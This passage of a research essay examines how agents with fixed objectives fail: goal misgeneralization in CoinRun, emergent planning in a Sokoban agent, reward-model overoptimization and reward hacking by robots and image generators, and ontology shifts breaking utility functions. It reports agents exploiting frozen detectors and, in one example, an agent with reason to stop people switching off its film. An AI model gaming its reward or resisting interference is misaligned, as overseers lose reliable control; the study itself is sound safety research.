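Here z is the result of the game and v is the critic's estimate of it. The middle term is the policy error, with p and π as in MuZero's loss. If the search tried three moves 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the middle term is 0.82. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the policy matches the search. The improved policy guides the next searches, which provide better targets.

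Neither formula scores the policy's actions against the objective. In AlphaZero, the rules of chess determine z, but z appears only in the critic's term. The objective influences the policy mainly through the choices the search has already made.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that, after training, MuZero still played Atari games well when it chose actions by policy alone. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, using a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%. A version that used deep search only to produce training targets, and then acted by policy, had a median score of 68.5%. A version whose targets came from looking one step ahead scored 46.7%. The paper concludes that planning is most useful during learning. Developers therefore have a reason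 to switch the planner off after training, even though it is the part that consults the objective.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a planner's skill a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer to predict the resulting 15 billion or so estimates, then had it play whichever move it rated highest, without any search.

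The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used for the training data, was rated 2711. A player rated that much lower should expect to score about 9 points in 100 games. Search made an even larger difference for AlphaZero, which was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 with its policy alone.

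The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves away the mate is, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed up a mate in three moves for a mate in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could keep switching between winning plans until it drew or lost. The training targets matched the objective, since a slow win counts as much as a fast one, but a program without search also needs information about which move makes progress.

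Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate, now a draw, counted as a win for the player who forces it. A programmer could change the rule in Stockfish, and its search would immediately score every stalemate it reached correctly, although the trained network it uses to evaluate unfinished games would still be out of date. The transformer would keep avoiding stalemate in winning positions until somebody produced new estimates and retrained it. The original estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single machine.

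### Different goals, same behaviour

A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is correct and never changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game about running and jumping past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, the term Byrnes uses for a critic that departs from the reward function in new situations.

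*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent on the baseline policy got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

These agents learned by trial and error rather than by copying a planner, but distillation would leave the same ambiguity. In the training levels, a planner with the correct reward function would run right to get the coin, just as it would if it were rewarded for touching the end wall. A policy that had learned either goal would match the planner's actions, so LeCun's loss would be 0 in both cases. If the coin were then moved, the planner would go to its new position, provided its encoder and world model handled the change, but the policy might run to the wall. A planner with a learned reward predictor, like MuZero, might also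 run to the wall, because the predictor could have learned to predict the 10 points for reaching the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running. The reward function specified the coin, so an engineer who had read only that function would have misjudged both the critic, which valued the wall, and the policy, which simply went right.

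Agents missed the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But the amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it could appear across quite a large area. Designers also have to guess which features to vary, which is easy for a coin but harder for a robot, whose training may contain thousands of coincidences like the coin's fixed position.

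### Planning inside a policy

Some policies do more than react. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no separate world model or planner.

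The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, and in some cases the agent appeared to replace a blocked route with a longer one.

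Bush and colleagues then altered the activity to see whether these routes affected behaviour. In levels built with a short and a long route, they suppressed the short route in the agent's activity and added the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the agent's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

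Ordinary reward training can therefore produce a planner inside a policy. The planner must have some way of ranking plans, but this is stored in the weights, and the study didn't isolate it or compare it with the reward function. If the agent had learned the wrong goal, as in CoinRun, it would plan competently for that goal, and editing the reward function after training would have no effect on it. The probes might allow some oversight, because people could read a plan before the agent carried it out. But Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to look for, in a world of 64 squares, and they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in more general environments.

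Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a broader result. They consider an agent that people can give many different goals, each with up to n subgoals. Suppose it always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices alone contain enough information to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

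√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.14. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, and its action indicates which is more likely to succeed. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses this model for planning. It also doesn't cover a policy distilled for one fixed cost, because it assumes that the policy receives its goal as an input. But a sufficiently versatile policy in LeCun's agent would contain a second world model in its weights. If builders closed off a corridor and engineers updated only the separate world model, the policy would still contain the old layout.

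### How an old policy restricts a new search

Even a planner may not respond to a corrected objective if it relies on a policy trained before the correction. LeCun suggests using the policy to draft a plan, which the planner then improves. Suppose the draft takes a robot past somebody on a ladder, and engineers have just raised the penalty for doing so. A gradient-based search makes small changes to the draft, so it might find a slightly wider path round the ladder but never reach the better plan, which is to wait.

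AlphaZero and MuZero have a similar weakness, because the bonus in their selection rule depends on the policy's probability for an action, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the policy prior. Suppose waiting is now the best action, but the old policy gives it a prior of only 0.001. In MuZero an untried action starts with a value of 0, so after 50 simulations its total is

0 + 0.001 × √50 / (1 + 0) × 1.25 ≈ 0.009.

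If the search's leading action has an average value of 0.5, the search never tries waiting, so the corrected reward function never scores it. The bonus for waiting would take more than 40,000 simulations to reach 0.5, even with the slow increase in the factor 1.25.

Some programs give untried actions a higher starting value. The framework used for *OptionZero* (2025) assigns them the average value of the actions already tried. If the search has tried only the favourite, waiting then has a total of 0.509. But the favourite also receives a bonus, about 0.17 after 50 tries, so the search still doesn't try waiting.

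To counter this bias, AlphaZero's developers added random noise to the policy's probabilities during training. If the noise raised the probability of waiting to 0.1, the bonus for waiting would grow to 0.88 over 50 simulations, and the search would try it. But the noise affects only the first action of each imagined sequence, so the search can still overlook a plan whose second step has a low probability. Engineers who change the reward function after training would also have to turn the noise back on.

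### Bringing the policy up to date

The most direct remedy is to keep distilling the planner into the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a version of MuZero, called Reanalyze, that uses its newest networks to search again from situations stored in its memory. The new results are the policy's targets in 80% of training updates. They built Reanalyze to learn more from limited data, but engineers could also use it to replan old situations under a corrected objective. They would first have to correct any learned reward predictor, which proved difficult in the LoCA tests, and reduce the old policy's influence on the search.

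Replanning could also take a long time. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose an action, and at that speed one machine would need about 18.5 days to replan 100,000 situations. Meanwhile, the robot would follow a partly outdated policy. Its memory would contain mostly situations the old policy had led to. If the robot had always squeezed past ladders, it would have few records of what happens when it waits.

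Checking a policy's actions takes less computing than planning them. Before the robot acts, the world model could predict the result of the proposed action, and the current cost function could score that result. If the cost was too high, the robot would either stop or switch to planning. The check requires one prediction per action, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC tried 8,000 candidates for each action. If the cost function were corrected, the check would use the new version immediately.

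Ruoss and colleagues added two checks of this kind to their chess program. If a move would draw the game by repeating a position for the third time, the program resets that move's estimated chance of winning to 50%. If its five best moves all have estimates above 99%, the program checks them with Stockfish and, once Stockfish confirms them, plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The first check looks only one move ahead, so the program can still reach a position where its opponent can force a repetition. A robot's check would similarly miss harm that comes later. Adding a critic would help the check account for later harm, but the critic can be wrong too, and in CoinRun it would have given running to the wall a high rating.

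Such a check is also better at catching harmful actions than missed opportunities. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, the reward function does not penalize it. The mistake is apparent only when compared with the reward for going back to the coin, and finding that alternative requires planning.

A robot could therefore use its policy in empty corridors and plan whenever a mistake would be serious. Hamrick and colleagues note that agents that plan before acting often adapt quickly to new situations, while policies trained with a model can be brittle outside familiar ones. In their own experiments, however, planning with a good enough model made up for small changes in the environment but didn't produce strong performance in very different ones.

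Some part of the robot would also have to recognize when the stakes were high. If that part is a trained network, it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy. The policy's hesitation would be a poor guide, since the CoinRun agents ran past the coin without any sign of difficulty. In an emergency, there may be no time to plan. If somebody steps in front of the robot, a coded rule that stops the wheels when a distance sensor detects an obstacle is more useful than a slow planner.

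For slower decisions, engineers would have to choose how much the old policy should guide the planner. In He and colleagues' tests, MuZero's search did badly without such guidance. But after the objective changes, the best action may be unfamiliar, and the world model predicts unfamiliar actions poorly. The robot would then need some supervised practice at waiting beside ladders before its planner could judge that option reliably.

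## Frozen detectors under optimization pressure

The intrinsic drives LeCun proposes include enjoying the joy of people nearby and disliking their pain. Byrnes has tried to work out how to build such a drive. In his version, engineers record video from the robot's camera while it moves about at random. They pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into one score per frame, using a weighted average in which pain counts negatively. They then train a network to predict this score for any frame, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

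Byrnes isn't sure that LeCun had this in mind, and invites him to write out something better. A reader objected that LeCun's cost module would take latent states as input rather than video frames. That could make the labelling harder, because people can judge a picture of a face but not a list of numbers.

### Two generalization problems

Byrnes sees two places where this design could fail. The first is the frozen classifier, which learned from ordinary frames but has to score whatever the agent encounters later. The second is the critic, which can misjudge plans unlike any the agent has tried. Perfecting one would not fix the other's errors, and a perfect critic would still predict the classifier's wrong scores.

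The example of people on heroin drips in Byrnes's discussion of sympathy reward illustrates the first problem. If they keep thanking the robot for the drug, the classifier might give the scene the maximum score for company, interaction, joy and praise, and the minimum for pain.

The agent's search for high scores leads it to whatever the classifier or the critic overrates, just as a planner's search leads it to a world model's mistakes. Such errors matter more than they would if the agent met them only by chance. Byrnes therefore calls both problems adversarial, with the agent itself as the adversary. In one of his examples, an agent that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own and discovers that certain textures raise the classifier's score far more than any real scene does. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from switching the film off.

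### The statistics of choosing the highest score

Suppose a plan's score U is its true value V plus an error X. Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value of a plan with score u, which in this case is

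E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, and the other half of the score is error. Plans with higher scores are still better on average, so searching harder does no harm.

This changes if the errors have heavy tails, which means that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The last column of the table uses the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, for the errors:

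| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

A true value of 10 is almost impossible under the bell curve, but a Cauchy error of 10 is only unusual. A plan that scores 10 therefore almost certainly scores that high because of an error. As the score rises further, the expected true value falls towards 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

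*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. It also showed that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but no more true value than the original model. Suppose the reward model scores one in a million of the original model's answers 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 point, at a KL divergence of only 0.006.

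Kwa and colleagues also proved a more encouraging theorem. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. They tested two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails.

However, they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. In their example of what can go wrong without independence, a detector scores very good and very bad plans exactly, but its errors on mediocre plans are normally distributed, with twice the spread of the true values. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet the very highest scores go to mediocre plans.

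Byrnes's classifier can't produce heavy-tailed errors, because its ratings have an upper limit. But that limit also lets many plans tie for the top rating of 10. If one plan in a million deserves a 10 and one in a thousand gets a 10 by mistake, about 999 of every 1,000 top-rated plans were rated wrongly.

### When more optimization makes things worse

Gao and colleagues found that true value can fall as the score rises, although it should keep rising if errors are normally distributed and independent. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

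They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, much as a planner picks the best of n plans. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

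The values of a and b depend on the proxy and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to 0 at d = 10. Somebody who watched only the proxy's score could see steady improvement. These values make the arithmetic easy, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. The largest test used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2.

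Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they were harder to overoptimize.

The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring for a design in which the detector stays fixed while the rest of the agent improves. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and warn that the pattern may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

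### Robots that open the wrong drawer

More recent experiments use detectors that evaluate camera images, as the one in Byrnes's reconstruction would. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen network that estimates from eight video frames the probability that the robot has completed the instructed task.

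Training raised the success rate from about 17% to 27%. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed at the task but opened another drawer, from 14% to 25%. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer was open, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2. They then tried the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

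| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The usual checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure is high because little happens in most failed attempts, which makes them easy to recognize. When a success was compared with a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

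Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that balances the score against KL divergence:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × average of e^(score/β)

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Suppose every attempt had exactly the average score for its kind of outcome. Training with a β of 0.5, where a larger β means a stronger penalty for changing, would then raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, with both replacing low-scoring failures. A bad outcome can therefore become more common even if the detector scores it below a success, as long as it scores above the outcomes it replaces.

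Stronger general-purpose models have made similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Google model for robotics that gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to fit a nut using only a vision-language model's rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

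*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) tested this on 40 tasks. The robots started from random movements and learned only from a model's judgments of video. They reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In most failures, the judge's predicted score was high but true success was low. Both judges date from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

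### Distorted images and motionless video

An image generator can learn to produce flawed pictures when its detector doesn't check everything people care about. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator with an object detector as its reward and another with a model of human preferences. The object detector encouraged simple scenes with easily recognizable objects. The preference model encouraged oversaturated colours. Under every reward they tried, the pictures often contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged bodies.

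The researchers then tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such a fault and one that didn't. The object detector scored the faultless image higher in 46 pairs, the faulty one higher in 13, and both equally in the other 143. The detector was working as intended, since it recognizes objects and a bent racket is still a racket. Training on either reward did make the smaller generator's pictures more realistic, as rated by another AI model, but the preference reward made a larger generator's pictures less realistic.

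*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen reward model to score a video generator's latent states, which is closer to LeCun's cost module than scoring finished videos. Over 1,000 training updates, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality from 68 to 64. That run included an extra training term that kept the generator close to real videos. Without it, the pictures began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

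### Several detectors, or a larger one

One defence is to use several detectors and take the lowest score. If three detectors score a plan 9, 9 and 2, the planner uses the 2 rather than the average of 6.7. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this rule and another that subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. Neither rule showed any overoptimization with best-of-n sampling. With reinforcement learning, both also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

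The method fails if all three detectors wrongly give the plan a 9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, and that their disagreement can't reveal it. Three copies of Byrnes's classifier trained on the same labelled frames would probably share many errors. Combining different kinds of detector is better, but Hong and colleagues still found distorted objects when they used the preference model and the object detector together.

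A detector built for the known fault was more successful, though someone had to notice the bent rackets before it could be built. A prompt found using about 200 example images made an existing vision-language model pick the image without the fault in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this detector's score to the combined reward raised the smaller generator's realism rating from 0.48 to 0.58.

Larger detectors also help, though it is unclear how far. *RewardDance* (2025) scaled reward models for images and video up to 26 billion parameters and reports that they resist exploitation, citing as evidence that their scores stayed varied throughout training. This is good evidence that the generator hadn't settled on one high-scoring trick, but weaker evidence that the scores were right, since outputs can vary and still be wrong. *SoliReward* (2025) found clear gains between 1 and 8 billion parameters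 and smaller ones at 14 billion.

The training data may matter as much as size. Schroeder and colleagues' model, SOLE-R1, has only 8 billion parameters, but robots using it reached 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. Its training data included failed attempts, which the researchers made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and reversing parts of real videos. Robots exploited a version trained only on expert demonstrations much more often. The researchers still warn that policies can exploit the full model in unfamiliar conditions, and say that physical robots need separate safety constraints.

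An AI system may not need a trained judge if a program can check its results directly. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to show a route through a maze. When a vision-language model judged the videos, the generator learned to show confident movement along wrong paths. Training was stable when the rewards were computed from the correct path instead, but no program exists that can check empathy this way.

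### Penalties and limits on the search

Since detectors fail on unfamiliar inputs, designers could penalize plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes finds this idea promising but doesn't know how to develop it, because the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. The restriction would hinder a delivery robot much less than an agent meant to invent new technology. But it wouldn't have solved the drawer problem, because the robot in that case was already opening the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before training, so the behaviour was familiar.

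Designers can also limit the optimization. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. That can prevent the fall after the peak, but somebody has to know where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of training data. In their model, the true gain from M human comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

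σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values among possible answers and p is the share of answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. Raising the ceiling takes a great deal of data. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million increases it by only about 39%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

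These limits concern average quality, and a particular harm may increase with any amount of optimization. *CriticHack* found that wrong-drawer failures had already increased at every checkpoint examined, and that gentler training only slowed the increase.

The formula suggests a test engineers can run before training. They let the initial policy make between 120 and 512 attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether the bad attempts score higher than the ones they would replace. The test was right in all nine cases, seven of them predicted in advance. In one case, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a similar decoy. The test flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. But the test can find only failures that people know to look for and that the initial policy already produces.

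Luo and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the detector unchanged. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object the instruction didn't mention back where it started, renders the frames again, and gives the new frames to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate. The repair needs a simulator that can reset objects and an instruction that identifies the relevant ones.

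### Retraining the detector

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces part of the problem in image generators to an asymmetry: the policy keeps updating while the reward model stays the same. The direct answer is to keep updating the reward model too. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the optimization into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, the gold score should rise by

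b × d × log k

With b = 0.1, d = 10 and four rounds, the predicted gain is about 1.4, assuming a and b stay the same from round to round.

Su and colleagues retrained much more often, updating the reward model ten times for every update of the generator. They trained it on the generator's latest videos alongside real videos that people had labelled as good or bad. After 600 updates, the movement score had risen from 68 to 87, although image quality had fallen slightly. Retraining didn't prevent a collapse in a version without two of the constraints that tied the generator to real videos. Its movement score reached 84 at update 350 and fell to 17 by update 450.

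The method would be harder to apply to a robot. It trains the reward model to rank good real videos above whatever the generator currently produces, which makes sense when real video is the standard. But a robot might find a better way to help somebody than any in its recordings, and this training would teach the reward model to rank that below the recordings.

Retraining also gives up the immutability that LeCun wanted. If the reward model learns from the agent's own behaviour, the agent can influence what the reward model learns, and drift becomes possible again. As a compromise, Leventov suggests thinking of "immutable" as learning very slowly. People would revise the intrinsic cost only between versions of the agent, with caution and proper governance.

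That would let people correct known mistakes, such as a preference for the wrong drawer. But a planner can find a plan that the detector overrates in its first search, without hundreds of training updates, and carry it out long before anyone has labelled the result or released the next version.

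## What a fixed objective refers to when the world model changes

A detector that judges every scene correctly when engineers freeze it can still fail later, because the world model that supplies its inputs keeps learning. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of an agent's ontology, the set of things and properties its world model uses to describe the world. When the ontology changes, an objective written for the old one may refer to something else or to nothing.

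### An agent that makes diamonds

The *diamond maximizer* is a thought experiment about how to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is far easier to define than human welfare, because its amount is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

The tutorial *ontology identification* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent's world model represents each atom as an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function, which scores states of the world, counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then discovers that atoms have parts, and its new model describes protons, neutrons and electrons but contains no type-6 objects.

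A person would say that the carbon atoms are still there and have turned out to contain six protons. But nobody wrote that into the program. If the function finds no type-6 objects, it returns 0 however many diamonds exist. Suppose the agent is now 99.9999% sure that atoms have parts. Plan A makes 1,000 diamonds if they do and none if they don't. Plan B makes no diamonds if atoms have parts and one if they don't. The expected scores are

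Plan A: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0

Plan B: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

The agent chooses plan B, so it acts entirely on a possibility that it considers almost certainly false.

Programmers could try to prevent this by allowing only world models in which atoms are indivisible. The agent would still have to explain its experimental results. According to the tutorial, its simplest explanation would probably be that it is connected to an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, in ways that are hard to guess.

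The programmers want the agent to reconnect its old goal to the new model, which the tutorial calls utility rebinding. Part of this looks mechanical, such as replacing "type 6" with "six protons", but part of it needs a decision about values. One such decision is whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. The definition in *diamond maximizer* includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only people who already knew about neutrons could have written that definition.

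The tutorial compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are people. Somebody who had met only humans and rocks could easily sort everything into people and things. Chimpanzees have some human mental abilities and lack others, and the old categories don't determine how much the animals should matter.

An agent that can identify its programmers could ask them about such cases. But if its model defined programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, the same discovery could leave it unable to identify them.

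This problem could affect even a delivery robot, whose work has little to do with new physics. According to the tutorial, it is likely to arise well before any discovery of that kind, because a learning agent will keep changing how it represents familiar things, if only to save computation. Engineers might locate the concept of carbon by showing the agent graphite and diamonds and recording which parts of the model respond, but the next revision of the model could move the concept somewhere else.

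### Two features that change places

Suppose the robot's frozen cost function reads two numbers from the latent state. Feature 1 is high when a person is in pain, and feature 2 is high when the floor is wet:

cost = 10 × feature 1 + feature 2

A scene with somebody in pain on an almost dry floor has the values (0.9, 0.1), so its cost is 9 + 0.1 = 9.1. Then engineers retrain the encoder, and the two features swap places. The same scene now has the values (0.1, 0.9), and its cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

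The world model can predict just as well as before if its weights change to match the new order. It now calculates the floor's future wetness from feature 1 instead of feature 2. The prediction error is the same for either order, so training does not push the system back to the old one.

The effect on behaviour can be drastic. Suppose somebody has slipped and hurt themselves, so pain and wetness are both 0.9, and the robot has time either to help the person or to mop the floor:

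| Plan | Pain afterwards | Wetness afterwards | Cost before retraining | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Mop the floor | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Before retraining the robot helps, and afterwards it mops, although nobody has touched the cost function.

An exact swap is unlikely while an encoder learns gradually from its existing weights, but much more plausible when engineers train a new encoder from scratch, because the order of the features is then arbitrary. In his critique, Byrnes raises the general question of how LeCun's immutable cost module is supposed to work if the latent states it reads keep changing.

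The swap is in one respect an easier problem than the diamond maximizer's, because the new latent state contains exactly the same information as the old one. A translator could therefore restore the original meaning without deciding anything about values. By contrast, when the diamond maximizer discovers neutrons, its new model contains distinctions the old one lacked.

### De Blanc's translation between models

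*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to build such a translator for world models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has the tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

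The programmers wrote a utility function U for the old states. De Blanc looks for a mapping φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U to the result. The search also needs a second mapping from old states to new ones, here called ψ.

A good pair of mappings lets either model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. In symbols, the agent chooses φ and ψ to minimize

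Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions over all starting states.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, found this translation:

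| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end. Suppose the programmers had instead given a utility of 1 to the old position 3. The same mapping would give 1 to the new position 4 and about 0.5 to the new position 3. That is a reasonable compromise, but the programmers might have meant "one step from the right end" or "just past the middle", and neither model contains the information to tell which.

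The method would also undo the swapped features, as long as pain and wet floors have different causes and effects. A mapping that matched old pain to new wetness would score badly because it would predict that mopping relieves pain. To make the comparison, the agent would need a saved copy of its old world model.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A world model with just 20 on-or-off features would have about a million states, and φ would have about a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous quantities such as those in a robot's latent state. Different runs of the search also stopped at different answers, even in the corridor.

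A better search wouldn't help with distinctions that the old model couldn't make. Suppose the robot's old model had a single state for a calm person, which covered both contented and sedated people, and the new model distinguishes the two. Then φ maps both to the old state, so they get the same utility. A programmer who had thought about sedation would almost certainly have scored them differently.

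### Goals specified by description

Instead of translating a finished utility function, programmers could write a description of what they mean and have the agent find it in each new model. This is the approach of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then searches it for structures that match the programmers' specifications, which can include text, images and sounds. One example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent usually can't be certain of John Smith's health, so it averages over the possible states z of its model q, given its history h:

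u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

If the model gives an 80% chance that John Smith is healthy, the utility is 0.8.

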